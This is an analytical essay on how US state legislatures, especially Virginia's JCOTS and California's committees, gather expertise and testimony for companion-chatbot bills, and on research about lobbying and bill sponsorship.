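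A House subcommittee heard HB 635 on the morning of February 4, with six other bills on its agenda. Citizen Portal's *Virginia subcommittee carries bill on companion chatbots and minors after emotional testimony* (2026) describes the hearing, but an AI system wrote the article and got Maldonado's first name wrong, so its details should be treated with some caution. By this account, a representative of a parents' coalition described a boy who died by suicide six months after he began talking to chatbots. The Northern Virginia Technology Council and the Chamber of Progress asked for more study. The council's speaker objected to the bill's definitions and to a private right of action, a clause that lets injured people sue. He warned that companies would over-comply, presumably by restricting more than the law required. Maldonado defended the right to sue as a remedy for parents if the attorney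 general declined to act.

The subcommittee recommended carrying the bill over to 2027, and the full committee did so on February 9, according to the Virginia House of Delegates' *Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2026). SB 796 passed the Senate 39–1 on February 17, but the same House committee carried it over on March 2, according to the House's *Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee Agenda* (2026). The committee carried over both bills by voice vote, so there is no record of how individual members voted.

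The request for more study had some substance, even if the delay also suited the companies. The legislature already had the snapshot JCOTS had published eight months earlier, but the snapshot didn't settle how to define a companion chatbot or who should enforce a law. Industry groups and committee members were arguing about both questions.

Lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. Hayes, who chairs both the House committee and JCOTS, said an AI bill couldn't conflict with Virginia's data protection law, cost the state much, or clash with the White House order that threatened states' broadband money. He has worked in technology management for 30 years and also thought many of the bills were premature and technically unsound. "We're not in the business of passing ideas," he said in VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026). A study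 could help with the technical problems, but not with the threat to the broadband money.

Hayes's two posts shorten the route from research to legislation, because Hayes both receives the staff's advice and chairs the committee that hears the bills. They also give one legislator a great deal of power. If Hayes disagrees with a JCOTS report, House members who support it still have to get their bills through Hayes's committee.

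### From a letter to a report

Committees can refer bills to JCOTS by letter, and they referred eight in 2026. The commission's May handouts, filed with its *Electronic Participation Policy* (2026), set out the work planned for each. Two bills would get workgroup meetings, three would get a brief listing the main stakeholders and recent literature, and one, on age checks in app stores, would get a bill study. For the other two, HB 635 and SB 796, Allmann would expand the 2025 snapshot. A statute also required JCOTS to study whether independent organizations could verify the safety of AI products. It listed six matters to consider and set a deadline of November 1. JCOTS planned to contract with a university for the research.

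The letter on chatbots gave Allmann more freedom than a statute would have. She told Hendrix that the remit, how to mitigate the harms associated with chatbots, was "pretty broad." She could start from the two bills and recommend something else.

Allmann worked from published research, reports by other organizations and interviews. The people JCOTS thanks for information come from eight organizations, including the research institute Data & Society, NYU's technology policy center, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the advocacy group Encode. Two of the eight are trade associations, one for video games and one for the computer and communications industry. The list includes no chatbot makers, clinicians or teenagers, which is a serious gap in a report about private conversations. Allmann was aware of part of this gap, since the report recommends asking young people for their views on the next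 draft bill.

The staff also changed their position in the second report. In 2025, Allmann wrote that it was important to distinguish assistants, agents and companions, though she acknowledged that the lines were blurry. A year later, she concluded that marketing labels were a poor basis for regulation. A task force that published its only report in 2025 would have left legislators with the earlier categories.

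JCOTS therefore recommends a definition that covers all AI chatbots. It would also replace exemptions by use, such as the usual one for customer service, with exemptions for products that have built-in limits, such as no memory between conversations, or whose companies demonstrate safeguards in a risk assessment. This seems better than relying on labels, because a company can't escape the law by calling its companion a tutor. It also partly addresses the evidence that marketed companions did much worse in simulated crises. That study tested only 25 products, 15 of them companions, but if the difference is real, more companions should fail the assessment. The drawback is that someone would have to judge the assessments.

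The report organizes its policy options under six principles:

1. Mitigate extreme harms for all users, with crisis protocols, a way to report harmful conversations, and a ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals.
2. Target design features. Chatbots would by default be less sycophantic, seem less human and have no romantic mode, and users could leave a conversation easily.
3. Mandate transparency, including risk assessments and incident reports filed with state health agencies.
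4. Enable user choice, with settings that adults can change and parents can control for their children.
5. Enable legislative learning. JCOTS would review the reported data after one year and suggest improvements.
6. Engage affected communities, especially young people.

Some of the options are weaker than others by Allmann's own account. The report recommends a permanent notice that the chatbot isn't human and a break reminder every two hours, while many other states' bills set the interval at three. But Allmann told Hendrix that such disclosures may not be very effective, and that interrupting an emotional conversation can cause distress. The report would have been more useful if it had included how confident she was in each option.

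Enforcement is a bigger problem because, as Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) notes, the state has no agency with the technical expertise to carry out an AI law. JCOTS would send the risk assessments to the state's mental health department, which would write guidance with help from industry, other agencies and academics.

The commission voted on the report at its October meeting, not when Allmann presented it. The August 5 agenda (JCOTS, 2026) lists a vote for two other studies but not for this one. In *Virginia lawmakers hope to change the way we chat with AI bots*, Thompson (2026) reported that lawmakers had approved priorities for regulating chatbots, focusing on child safety, parental controls and mental health risks. The emphasis on children is narrower than the report's. Allmann had argued for making chatbots safer for everyone, partly because adults have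 been harmed too.

A few days later a second permanent body, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), published its own study of AI. According to the study's resolution, JCOTS had reviewed "some specific aspects of AI" (JLARC website, 2026). JLARC called for more expertise, both to oversee state agencies' use of AI and to write AI laws (Dickens, 2026, *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI’s use within state government*). It also found unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risks (Mirshahi, 2026, *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*). Virginia's IT agency has about 350 employees, so a large technical staff evidently isn't enough if its work doesn't include assessing AI.

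Kutner (2026) reported in *Delegate* that Hayes predicted Virginia will regulate AI in 2027. The legislature will then have two chatbot bills from the last session, a report that differs from both, and a set of priorities, and someone will still have to combine them into one text.

### Can a legislature act on evidence this thin?

Allmann recommended legislation while conceding that there is little evidence of a general causal link between chatbots' design and emotional harm. She argued that waiting is also risky because more people may be hurt in the meantime, and that the legislature can correct the law later if it makes companies report data now.

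Much of this argument relies on a comparison with social media, which supports it less than it first appears to. JCOTS cites a 2019 review of more than 80 reviews and key studies on digital technology and teenagers' well-being, which found a small negative correlation and a lot of low-quality research. The science is still unsettled. Allmann takes this as a reason not to wait for scientists. But it is also what one would expect if the average effect were small, in which case an early law aimed at the average teenager might have achieved little.

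The comparison supports disclosure better than it supports design rules. JCOTS cites a $375 million verdict against Meta in New Mexico for misleading the public about safety, and whistleblowers' testimony about how technology companies treated child safety. Both suggest that legislators can't rely on companies to volunteer what they know, but neither shows which design rules would have worked.

According to evidence given to the British government, documented harm to individuals has often been enough to regulate unsafe products. When a toy chokes a child, one case is enough to show what went wrong. Chatbot cases are harder to judge because suicide usually has several causes, and a chat log can't show whether the person would have lived without the chatbot. But a log can show that a chatbot encouraged someone to die, which is a product failure whatever happened next. A legislator can require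 a crisis protocol without knowing whether chatbots raise the suicide rate, as long as chatbots sometimes respond this badly and a better response is technically possible.

The case for changing a chatbot's personality is weaker. A rule that makes chatbots less warm by default affects every user, including those who benefit from the warmth. In a Common Sense Media survey that JCOTS cites, nearly 40% of teenagers who used AI companions said they had applied social skills practiced with the AI in their real relationships. They may be misjudging this, but nobody has shown that they are. JCOTS proposes defaults that adults can switch off, which limits the possible damage and is a good reason to prefer its version to a ban.

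The plan to learn from the law also has limits. Suppose one company reports 10,000 crisis referrals and another reports 1,000. The first may have a more dangerous product, more users, or better detection. Even good reports wouldn't show whether a break reminder prevented any harm, because there would be no comparable group of users without one. To find out, Virginia could require large companies to test a safeguard on some users before extending it to everyone, or let researchers run the test. JCOTS's one-year review would only check whether the reported information is any good, and a year is probably long enough for that.

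### Where other legislatures' staff get their knowledge

Allmann and Kuhn know of no direct counterpart to JCOTS in another state. Allmann told Hendrix that Kuhn looks for one at every conference she attends. One may still exist, and a large legislature such as California's may have similar knowledge spread among its committee staff. But most legislatures seem to rely on a mix of general research offices, temporary scientists, national organizations and, increasingly, AI tools.

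Central legislative offices, such as Virginia's Division of Legislative Services and North Dakota's Legislative Council, draft bills and answer members' questions on every subject. Their lawyers can explain what a clause would do and whether it conflicts with existing law. They have less time to read the research on emotional dependence on chatbots, and requests on that subject compete with requests on taxes and roads. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) depended on this kind of office before 2024 and managed three subcommittees and 17 meetings that year, so the arrangement can work, though the legislature got less research of its own.

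A science fellowship brings a scientist into government for a limited time. Virginia's program, COVES, started in 2020 and places graduate students in legislative offices, state agencies, companies and nonprofits for 12 weeks in summer. The Virginia Academy of Science, Engineering, and Medicine created it because too few scientists and engineers had the training to advise on policy. California's fellowship, run by the California Council on Science and Technology, takes people with doctorates and lasts a year, long enough for a fellow to follow a bill through a session.

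Fellows do a good deal of JCOTS's work. In 2025, two of them wrote the studies on rent-setting software and on labels for AI content, and the commission endorsed the recommendations on labels. In August 2026, a fellow presented the app store study, and an intern from the College of William & Mary presented one on government website addresses. A three-year partnership with the college provides the interns and gives JCOTS access to the college's library.

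Fellows cost a legislature little, and a doctoral student in data science may understand a technical standard better than anyone on the permanent staff. But fellows leave, and someone has to choose their topics, check their work and answer questions about it when the session starts in January. Fellows probably add most where someone like Kuhn or Allmann is already there to supervise them. States with research universities nearby also benefit more, and California, which has the longer program, already has far more legislative staff than most states.

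The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) serves all fifty states and is probably the best value of these sources for a small legislature. Its staff briefed North Dakota's interim committee, and members of a JCOTS advisory committee on blockchain worked from its spreadsheet of other states' laws. NCSL is less likely to know whether North Dakota's attorney general has anyone who could enforce a law like another state's, so someone in the state has to find that out.

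Legislative staff can now ask a chatbot to summarize a bill, a hearing or a hundred pages of research. Idaho issued guidance on staff use of AI in April 2026. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) disclosed in the methods section of its chatbot report that it used generative AI for background research and for notes in some interviews, but not to outline, write or edit the report. Other offices could easily copy this kind of disclosure so that legislators can see where an error might have come from.

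AI tools are cheap enough for any legislature, and they should help most where a few people cover every subject. They can save days of reading, but they can't supply data that companies keep private, and their output still needs checking. An AI-written account of the hearing on Virginia's HB 635 correctly reported that the subcommittee carried the bill over, but misnamed the delegate who introduced it. A staff member in another state, reading the summary to learn how Virginia had handled chatbots, probably wouldn't notice the wrong name, though anyone who works in the Virginia legislature would notice it at once.

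## Hearings, testimony and whom legislators listen to

Most legislators never serve on an AI task force, and many won't read a staff report on chatbots, so they are more likely to learn about a chatbot bill at the hearing where they vote on it. California's hearings are the easiest to follow because CalMatters, a news organization, publishes transcripts in its Digital Democracy database.

### Two minutes a witness

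In the California Assembly's privacy committee, each side of a bill gets two witnesses, who speak for two minutes each. Everyone else may give only a name, an organization and a position, as the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explains in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Prepared testimony on a bill lasts about eight minutes. The committee had eight bills on its agenda on June 23, 2026, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). CalMatters also records a hearing with 16 bills, held less than 12 hours after the committee's previous meeting.

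Members can also ask questions, and a bill usually has more than one hearing. But in CalMatters' count of 1,657 bills, legislators and witnesses spent an average of 32 minutes publicly discussing each bill that got a hearing in 2025. That is a short time to discuss a chatbot bill with a disputed definition, an age check and a crisis protocol.

The limits exist because there are so many bills. California's 120 legislators considered 2,522 in 2024, according to KQED's *Tensions Rise as California Legislators Keep Bill Negotiations Behind Closed Doors* (2024). Sabalow and Poschman (2025) report that CalMatters journalists saw more than a dozen instances over two months in 2025 of committee leaders cutting speakers off or barring them from talking. Lawmakers defended this by saying that hearings would otherwise run late into the night.

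Some members miss the testimony altogether. The California Senate's privacy committee opened its last hearing of the 2026 cycle without a quorum, the number of members it needs to vote, but let bill authors start presenting anyway (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection*, 2026). It had done the same in April, when Senator Padilla's bills went first (CalMatters transcript, April 2026). A senator who arrives late can still vote on a bill without having heard its witnesses.

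A bill's author usually chooses the main witnesses in support, who often come from the group behind the bill. When Assemblymember Mia Bonta presented AB 1979, a bill on health chatbots, one of the two witnesses was a board member of the California Nurses Association. In CalMatters' transcript, the witness calls the association the bill's "proud sponsor." (In California, a sponsor is an outside group that proposes or drafts a bill.) Advocacy groups also supply technical experts. Transparency Coalition's *Big Tuesday in Sacramento* (2025) describes how the group sent its team to three Senate committees in one day to testify on three AI bills. This helps an author who doesn't know any AI experts, but the committee then gets its expertise from people who already want the bill to pass. Opponents choose their witnesses in the same way, so a member who wants a neutral explanation has to get it from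 staff.

### A full hearing on one bill

On January 15, 2026, New York's Senate held a hearing on a single bill, the New York AI Act. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the Internet and Technology Committee and is the bill's Senate sponsor, heard from six panels of witnesses. The bill would regulate AI used in important decisions, such as those about hiring, housing and medical care, and would require audits.

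According to *Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026), union representatives spoke on the first panel, followed by trade associations and then organizations that use AI. Gonzalez had arranged for four academics and auditors to respond to them, and advocates and community representatives spoke last. This seems a much better way for legislators to learn than giving each side two minutes, because they could hear a claim and a rebuttal from someone with relevant experience on the same day.

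Trade associations objected that AI auditing was immature and would cost small companies too much. Danny Manimbo of Schellman, a firm that sells audits against the international standard ISO 42001, replied that the standard has existed since 2023 and that an audit costs $20,000 to $50,000 in the first year. That answers only part of the objection, because ISO 42001 covers how a company manages its AI and not what the AI produces, so a certificate wouldn't prove that a hiring tool treats applicants fairly. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation company and supported the bill's framework, called the field of AI evaluation small and underfunded, which was part of the trade associations' argument.

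Some of the most useful moments came when witnesses had no answer. A witness for Tech:NYC, a trade group, had argued that existing anti-discrimination law might be enough. When Senator Gustavo Rivera asked whether companies had argued in court that this law doesn't apply to AI tools, the witness couldn't speak to any cases. Gonzalez asked Alex Peña of the Partnership for New York City, a business group, when regulation would become appropriate, and got no direct reply. A witness may not have the facts at hand, but legislators at least learned what to ask next. Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance also conceded on the record that companies should have to assess the impact of high-risk uses.

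The written account calls for some caution because Gonzalez sponsored the bill, ran the hearing and published the report. For example, it presents the industry argument that existing state law is adequate as contradicting the argument that any new AI rules should be national, though someone could reasonably hold both views. But the Senate also posted the video and all the written testimony, so anyone can check the account against them.

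The two industry panels included nobody from a company that makes large language models. Six of their seven witnesses represented associations, and the seventh worked for the real estate company Zillow. Association staff can speak for many companies and often appear in several states. Meghan Pensyl, for example, testified to an Illinois Senate subcommittee three months later (Pensyl (2026), in *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl*). But association staff are unlikely to know what is in a particular company's chat logs.

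Nobody seems to have published a count of who testified on state AI bills in 2025 or 2026. The closest count, in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), covers six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. At those hearings, 21 people testified over 15 hours, or about 43 minutes per witness including senators' questions. Someone could make a similar count for California from the Digital Democracy transcripts, since witnesses there have to say whom they represent.

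### Letters, comments and the bill analysis

Before a California hearing, the committee's staff write a bill analysis, which explains the bill and lists the organizations that have sent letters for or against it. This is probably the most useful document for a member with eight bills to vote on. Outsiders can see who wrote but can't easily read the letters. Two bills in 2026 would have made the legislature post them, but neither got a hearing in the Assembly, according to CalMatters' *What are they trying to hide?* (2026). If a company makes a false claim about its chatbot in a letter, an independent researcher may not find out in time to correct it.

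Virginia posts written comments on bills. Five organizations commented on SB 796, one of the state's two chatbot bills, before a House committee carried it over in March 2026, and only one gave a Virginia address (Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for 03/02/2026 Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2026)). Two trade associations objected that companies would have to build psychological profiles of users to detect "emotional dependence", a serious drafting problem that a legislator can check against the bill's text. The Family Online Safety Institute asked whether the bill, which covered all ages, was meant to give minors separate protection, and how a smart speaker would display a notice.

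Mothers Against Media Addiction supported the bill, but much of its comment was about social media, cheating and fake nude images. It also said that ChatGPT had been in the public consciousness for about two years, when it had been over three, so the group may have reused an older text. None of the four comments posted as text cites a study. A committee member reading them would have learned a good deal about how the bill might go wrong, but little about how often chatbots harm people.

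*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments sent to federal agencies about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organizations cited more research and law. This is some evidence against the worry that companies bury regulators in technical material. But citation counts don't measure the quality of the sources, and a company's uncited statement about its own product might be more useful than ten citations. Legislators also don't have to read the comments they receive, whereas federal agencies must consider comments on a proposed rule.

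Letters can matter even if nobody learns anything technical from them. Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024), in *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, studied 1,914 California Assembly bills from 2001 to 2020 in areas affected by climate change. They scored each bill by the number and variety of the groups that wrote in support:

Score = √(S + 1) × ln(N + 1)

S is the number of supporting groups that were not major lobbyists in the previous session. N is the "effective number" of types of group, which is lower when one type dominates. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each type's share of the letters. If six of ten letters come from energy companies and one each from four other types of group, N is 1 ÷ (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 2.5. A bill on poultry farms with 23 letters and an N of 3.2 scored about 7, and so did an energy bill with 51 letters and an N of 1.6. A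 bill with no letters scored 0.

With all other variables at their averages, the predicted chance of passing committee was 52% at 0 and 84% at 7. The relationship was strongest when no major lobbyists wrote in support, and it disappeared when ten or more did. Bills that attracted more lobbying were less likely to pass.

This is encouraging for small groups, but the letters may not have caused the bills to pass. A popular, uncontroversial bill will attract varied supporters and would probably pass without their letters. Cohen and colleagues also couldn't see which side the lobbyists were on, and AI bills may work differently. If letters do help, it is probably because legislators learn from them who will be pleased by a yes vote. A school counselors' group could show its support in a letter without explaining anything about chatbots.

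### Stories against expert information

It is hard to tell from a hearing whether testimony changed anyone's mind, because all the members hear the same witnesses. An experiment can measure this better by randomly varying the information legislators receive. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports such an experiment, conducted by email with more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021 in partnership with an AI think tank.

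Each office got one of six emails. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. Each type had two versions, one about ethics and one about economic and technological competition. To measure engagement, Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar for legislators.

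Expert information raised engagement by 28% relative to the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control emails' plain description, 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. The two did about equally well, and so did the ethical and competitive versions.

In their experiment, Schiff and Schiff found that offices in more professional legislatures engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy. They note that the legislatures with the least access to information may need it most but are harder to reach.

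Clicks show that an email caught someone's attention, possibly an aide's, but not how legislators would vote. In their summary, Schiff and Schiff call stories "just as persuasive" as expert information, but they didn't measure whether anyone's opinion changed. The emails also came from a nonpartisan think tank, a year before ChatGPT's release. An email from a chatbot company or a grieving family might get a very different response today.

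Adam Zelizer's experiment in a southern state legislature came closer to testing whether information affects votes. Working for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, Zelizer met about 75 members and briefed each of them on four real bills, picked at random from 16, to see whether the information changed their positions. The host of the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* introduces the work as an optimistic account of lawmakers. Someone could run the same experiment with AI bills, which would be more informative than another study of clicks.

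### Whom legislators say they listen to

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and reported the results in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). Only 129 offices in 44 states replied, about 2%, and none were in California or Texas. Aides could answer for legislators. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and only about 43 replies came from Democrats. As with the Ohio poll, interest in AI probably influenced who replied.

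Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it is to listen to them on AI policy. The parties differed most over private companies, which Republicans ranked a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Republicans also gave more weight to the public, while Democrats gave more to international bodies, academics and the federal government, though the difference was less clear for the federal government.

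Democrats and Republicans ranked academics more similarly on specific AI issues than on AI policy in general. On AI policy in general, academics ranked second on average among Democrats and third among Republicans. Both parties ranked them second on ethical and social issues and third on security and economic competition. This suggests that a professor may get a fair hearing from both parties on a specific question, such as whether a chatbot can recognize suicidal thoughts. However, respondents may rank academics highly because it sounds responsible, but listen mainly to lobbyists they see every week.

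The parties disagreed much more about building expertise inside government. Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support legislation to increase government capacity and expertise in AI. Some Republicans may have objected to bigger government rather than to more knowledge of AI, and the question wasn't specifically about the legislature's own staff. But the gap could make it harder to fund technical staff, even where both parties want chatbots regulated. In the same survey, 65% of respondents preferred to start regulating AI now instead of waiting, with no significant difference between the parties.

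### Five early bills

In four case studies, Jacobson and colleagues traced how AI bills became law in three states between 2019 and 2022. They read or watched the hearings and compared the witnesses, arguments and votes.

In 2019 Idaho Representative Greg Chaney, a Republican, introduced HB 118, on algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that these tools were free of bias. At the hearing, another legislator denied that the tools were biased in the way supporters claimed, and a criminal defense lawyers' group called algorithmic bias a theoretical problem compared with the unfairness of cash bail. Chaney and the bill's other supporters then emphasized transparency, arguing that people should at least be able to see how the tools work. After the bill narrowly passed committee, Chaney accepted amendments that dropped the proof requirement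 but kept public access to the tools' documentation. The amended bill then passed unanimously.

Jeff Clayton, the director of a trade group for bail insurers, helped draft and amend HB 118 and testified for it. The insurers stood to lose business if algorithms replaced cash bail, but Clayton's argument for transparency was reasonable, so legislators can't judge testimony only by who is paying for it. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described an actual failure in Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, which had led to a lawsuit. That testimony interested some legislators who had opposed the bill.

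Illinois HB 2557, also from 2019, required employers to tell job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze a video interview. Jacobson and colleagues write that the House labor committee advanced it without debate or witnesses, though their appendix mentions three people who registered support at a House hearing, two of them for the Chamber of Commerce. They may have registered without speaking, which Illinois allows. The bill passed with bipartisan support. It required little of employers, and Representative Mary Flowers, a Democrat, worried that notice alone would give them cover to use biased tools.

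In 2021 Illinois amended the law with HB 53, which required employers that relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. This time a small group of Republicans voted no, although the bill only required reporting. Legislators evidently agreed on the 2019 law because it did so little.

**Colorado.** Two bills a year apart give the best case for academic testimony, and also a good illustration of why it is so hard to prove that it matters:

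| | SB 169, insurance pricing (2021) | SB 113, facial recognition (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Academic witnesses | None | Six, all in favor |
| Other support | Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups | A police chiefs' association backed a pause on new purchases |
| Opposed or seeking major changes | Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce, two insurance agents | The facial recognition company Clearview AI and a security industry association |
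| Whose AI | Private insurers | Police and public schools |
| Vote | Along party lines | Republicans divided |

Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the academics helped SB 113 win Republican votes. They may well be right, but the vote could easily have been the same without the academics, because almost everything else about the two cases differed too. The insurance industry was large, organized and experienced at lobbying, while Clearview was only five years old. SB 113 also restricted the government, which many Republicans prefer to restricting business, and some police supported it.

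The academics may also have come because the bill already had broad appeal. Jacobson and colleagues chose only bills that became law, so their cases exclude any that failed despite excellent academic testimony. To isolate the effect of academics, a researcher would need to compare many otherwise similar bills, including ones that failed. Even then, it would help to ask members who switched sides why they did so.

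### What a bereaved parent can tell a committee

On chatbot bills, the most powerful testimony often comes from parents whose children have died, or from people speaking for them, as at Virginia's hearing on HB 635. This testimony can also provide evidence. A parent with access to a child's account may have the whole conversation, which legislators seldom see. Legislators can learn from it when the child first mentioned suicide, whether the chatbot gave a crisis number, and whether it then carried on as before. They can use these details to write a crisis protocol.

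A parent who testifies about a child's conversations with a chatbot usually can't know how common such conversations are. Committees also rarely hear from families whose child was talked out of suicide by a chatbot, because those families seldom know it happened and have little reason to testify if they do. Some parents are also suing the company, and a court may not yet have tested their account. Legislators may be reluctant to question a grieving witness closely, which is humane but leaves weak points in the account unexamined.

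Parents who testify know more about the harm than about how to prevent it. A mother whose son talked to a chatbot every night for months gives a committee good reason to ask about long conversations, but she can't tell it whether break reminders would have helped.

Research on other subjects suggests that personal stories have mixed effects on legislators. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories can reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies. Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015) ran an experiment on access to healthy food with 496 participants and found that a statistical map seemed to affect legislators' responses only when paired with a story about an individual. Neither study involved a death or a chatbot, so they are weak evidence of how a committee will react to a bereaved parent. Still, they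 give advocates some reason to present stories and statistics together, and to test the combination first.

By the time a parent testifies, the company may have changed the product. A demonstration can show legislators how the current version behaves. The nonprofit CivAI showed California legislative staff how people can use AI to make phishing emails and compromising fake images, according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. Committee staff could similarly test a companion chatbot by posing as a troubled 14-year-old and recording the replies. They would have to repeat the test many times, in both long and short conversations, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. That would take a few days of staff time, and members could then ask the company about any failures staff found.

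## Bills written by advocacy groups

By the time a committee hears a chatbot bill, someone has already decided what counts as a chatbot, what its maker has to do and who can sue. In California that is often the bill's outside sponsor. (In many other states, "sponsor" means the legislator who introduces the bill.)

### What a sponsor does

A sponsor usually begins with a draft and looks for a legislator who already cares about the subject. Shaudi Falamaki Fulp, a former legislative lobbyist, told KQED that a sponsor also needs the right coalition and message. The legislature's lawyers put the draft into legal form, and the legislator introduces it.

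The sponsor then does much of the work that the legislator's staff would otherwise have to do, such as writing fact sheets, collecting letters from allied groups and finding witnesses. When Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53, the bill on frontier models, to the Assembly's privacy committee, he brought Adam Billen of Encode and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, according to CalMatters' transcript. Both groups were sponsors. Since the committee allows two witnesses a side, the sponsors supplied all the main testimony in favor.

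Opponents then ask for changes, and the bill's author decides which to accept. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener called the July 2025 text of SB 53 "a working draft" and invited feedback from anyone. But a sponsor has people who know the text well enough to explain overnight what a new exemption would do. Sponsors also count votes and tell the author which members are wavering and why. The author can still accept an amendment that the sponsor dislikes.

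### Lobbying as a subsidy

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that they do this to help their allies get more done. Legislators care about many issues but have too little time and staff for all of them, while a lobbyist specializes in a few. The lobbyist gives a like-minded legislator research, political intelligence and labor, so the office can do more about the opinions the legislator already holds. If lobbyists worked by changing minds or buying votes, they should concentrate on undecided legislators instead.

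In their model, a legislator divides a fixed amount of effort between one issue and everything else. Suppose a legislator has 100 hours and would spend 20 of them on chatbots. A lobbyist saves the legislator 10 hours by writing a speech the legislator was going to give anyway. If the legislator's priorities don't change, about 2 of those hours will go to chatbots and 8 to other bills, so the lobbyist's group gets little for its work.

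Hall and Deardorff think that lobbying usually works like a matching grant, because a lobbyist can't introduce a bill or negotiate with colleagues as a member can. Suppose an advocacy group adds an hour of work for every hour a member's office spends on chatbots. Twenty hours of the office's time then produce 40 hours' worth of progress, and the member has a reason to shift time from other subjects. A lower-priority issue may then get less attention, even though nobody lobbied against it.

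The theory predicts that groups will help their strongest allies most, seldom help uncommitted legislators and ignore their opponents. It also predicts that they will prefer productive offices, such as those of committee chairs. Groups without money for campaigns can still get access if their research is useful. Hall and Deardorff expect groups to try ordinary persuasion mainly when a legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt.

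"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" is about Congress, but the effects it describes should be stronger in a legislature short of staff. Ten hours of help adds 10% to a budget of 100 staff hours but only 1% to a budget of 1,000. However, the paper compares lobbying to a matching grant, which means the help depends on the office putting in work of its own. A North Dakota legislator with hardly any staff may be unable to make much use of a lobbyist who wants to work through every clause with an aide. A finished bill is the most useful help for that office, but it is also the kind the office is least able to check.

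Hall and Deardorff's theory makes lobbying look fairly benign, since a group has no reason to mislead a legislator who wants the same thing. But they acknowledge that allies can share a goal and still disagree about which policy would achieve it, which seems especially likely with AI. A legislator who wants fewer teenagers to harm themselves may have no view on how long a company should keep chat logs, and will tend to accept the advocacy group's view.

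### How often sponsored bills pass

California's committee staff name sponsors in many of their bill analyses, which makes sponsorship unusually easy to study there. Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, used analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found outside sponsors on 40% of the bills introduced and over 60% of those that became law. These figures imply that a sponsored bill was more than twice as likely to become law as an unsponsored one.

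Sponsored and unsponsored bills differ in other ways, so Kroeger also compared each sponsored bill with a similar unsponsored one. Kroeger matched the bills on length, number of cosponsors, whether the author belonged to the majority party, and whether the bill was local or urgent. Sponsored bills still passed about 40 percentage points more often.

That figure overstates what advocacy groups achieve, because state agencies and local governments also sponsor many bills. For bills with at least one sponsor from outside government, the advantage was 17 to 21 points, depending on the method of averaging. This is still a large advantage, and it is more relevant to a chatbot bill.

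Even the smaller figure is probably not all the sponsor's doing. Of two bills with the same length and number of cosponsors, one may be harmless and the other may threaten a large industry. Groups can also choose authors who are good at passing bills, as Hall and Deardorff predict. To test one alternative explanation, Kroeger accounted for whether any group had registered support for or opposition to bills in 2011–2012. Sponsorship still predicted passage, so it seems to involve more than having groups register their support.

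Hidden sponsorship could also distort the result, for example if groups kept their names off bills they expected to fail. To test this, Kroeger relabeled random samples of failed, unsponsored bills as sponsored. With 15% relabeled, a 44-point gap in one analysis shrank to 28 points. It disappeared only when Kroeger relabeled half of those bills.

People who know the legislature disagree about how often groups' sponsorship of bills is hidden. Kroeger describes a strong norm of naming sponsors and notes that one analysis named the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. In the late 1980s, analyses even named two companies that the FBI had invented for a corruption sting. But Rosenhall (2013), in *Interest groups often write legislation*, found that no rule requires disclosure, committees list sponsors inconsistently, and lobbyists and lawmakers decide privately whether to reveal a group's role. Everyone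 KQED interviewed thought the public record undercounts sponsored bills. Roger Dickinson, who carried seven of them as an Assembly member, said that no one likes to admit that an outsider wrote a bill.

The counts also depend on the method. KQED searched the 2013–2014 analyses for variations of "sponsored by" and found 712 sponsored bills, far fewer than 40% of the session's total. Like Kroeger, though, KQED found that sponsored bills passed more often, with 67% becoming law compared with 43% of all bills. All but four of the 120 legislators carried at least one sponsored bill.

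Legislators introduce fewer group bills as they gain experience. In Kroeger's models of the Assembly, the same member introduced about one fewer group bill in a second term than in the first, and 3.4 fewer in a third term than in the first. Members also introduced about four fewer bills of their own in their third term, so part of the drop may be because they introduce fewer bills of any kind. Kroeger still concludes that experienced members shift away from group bills, which makes sense if newcomers use them partly to make up for what they don't know.

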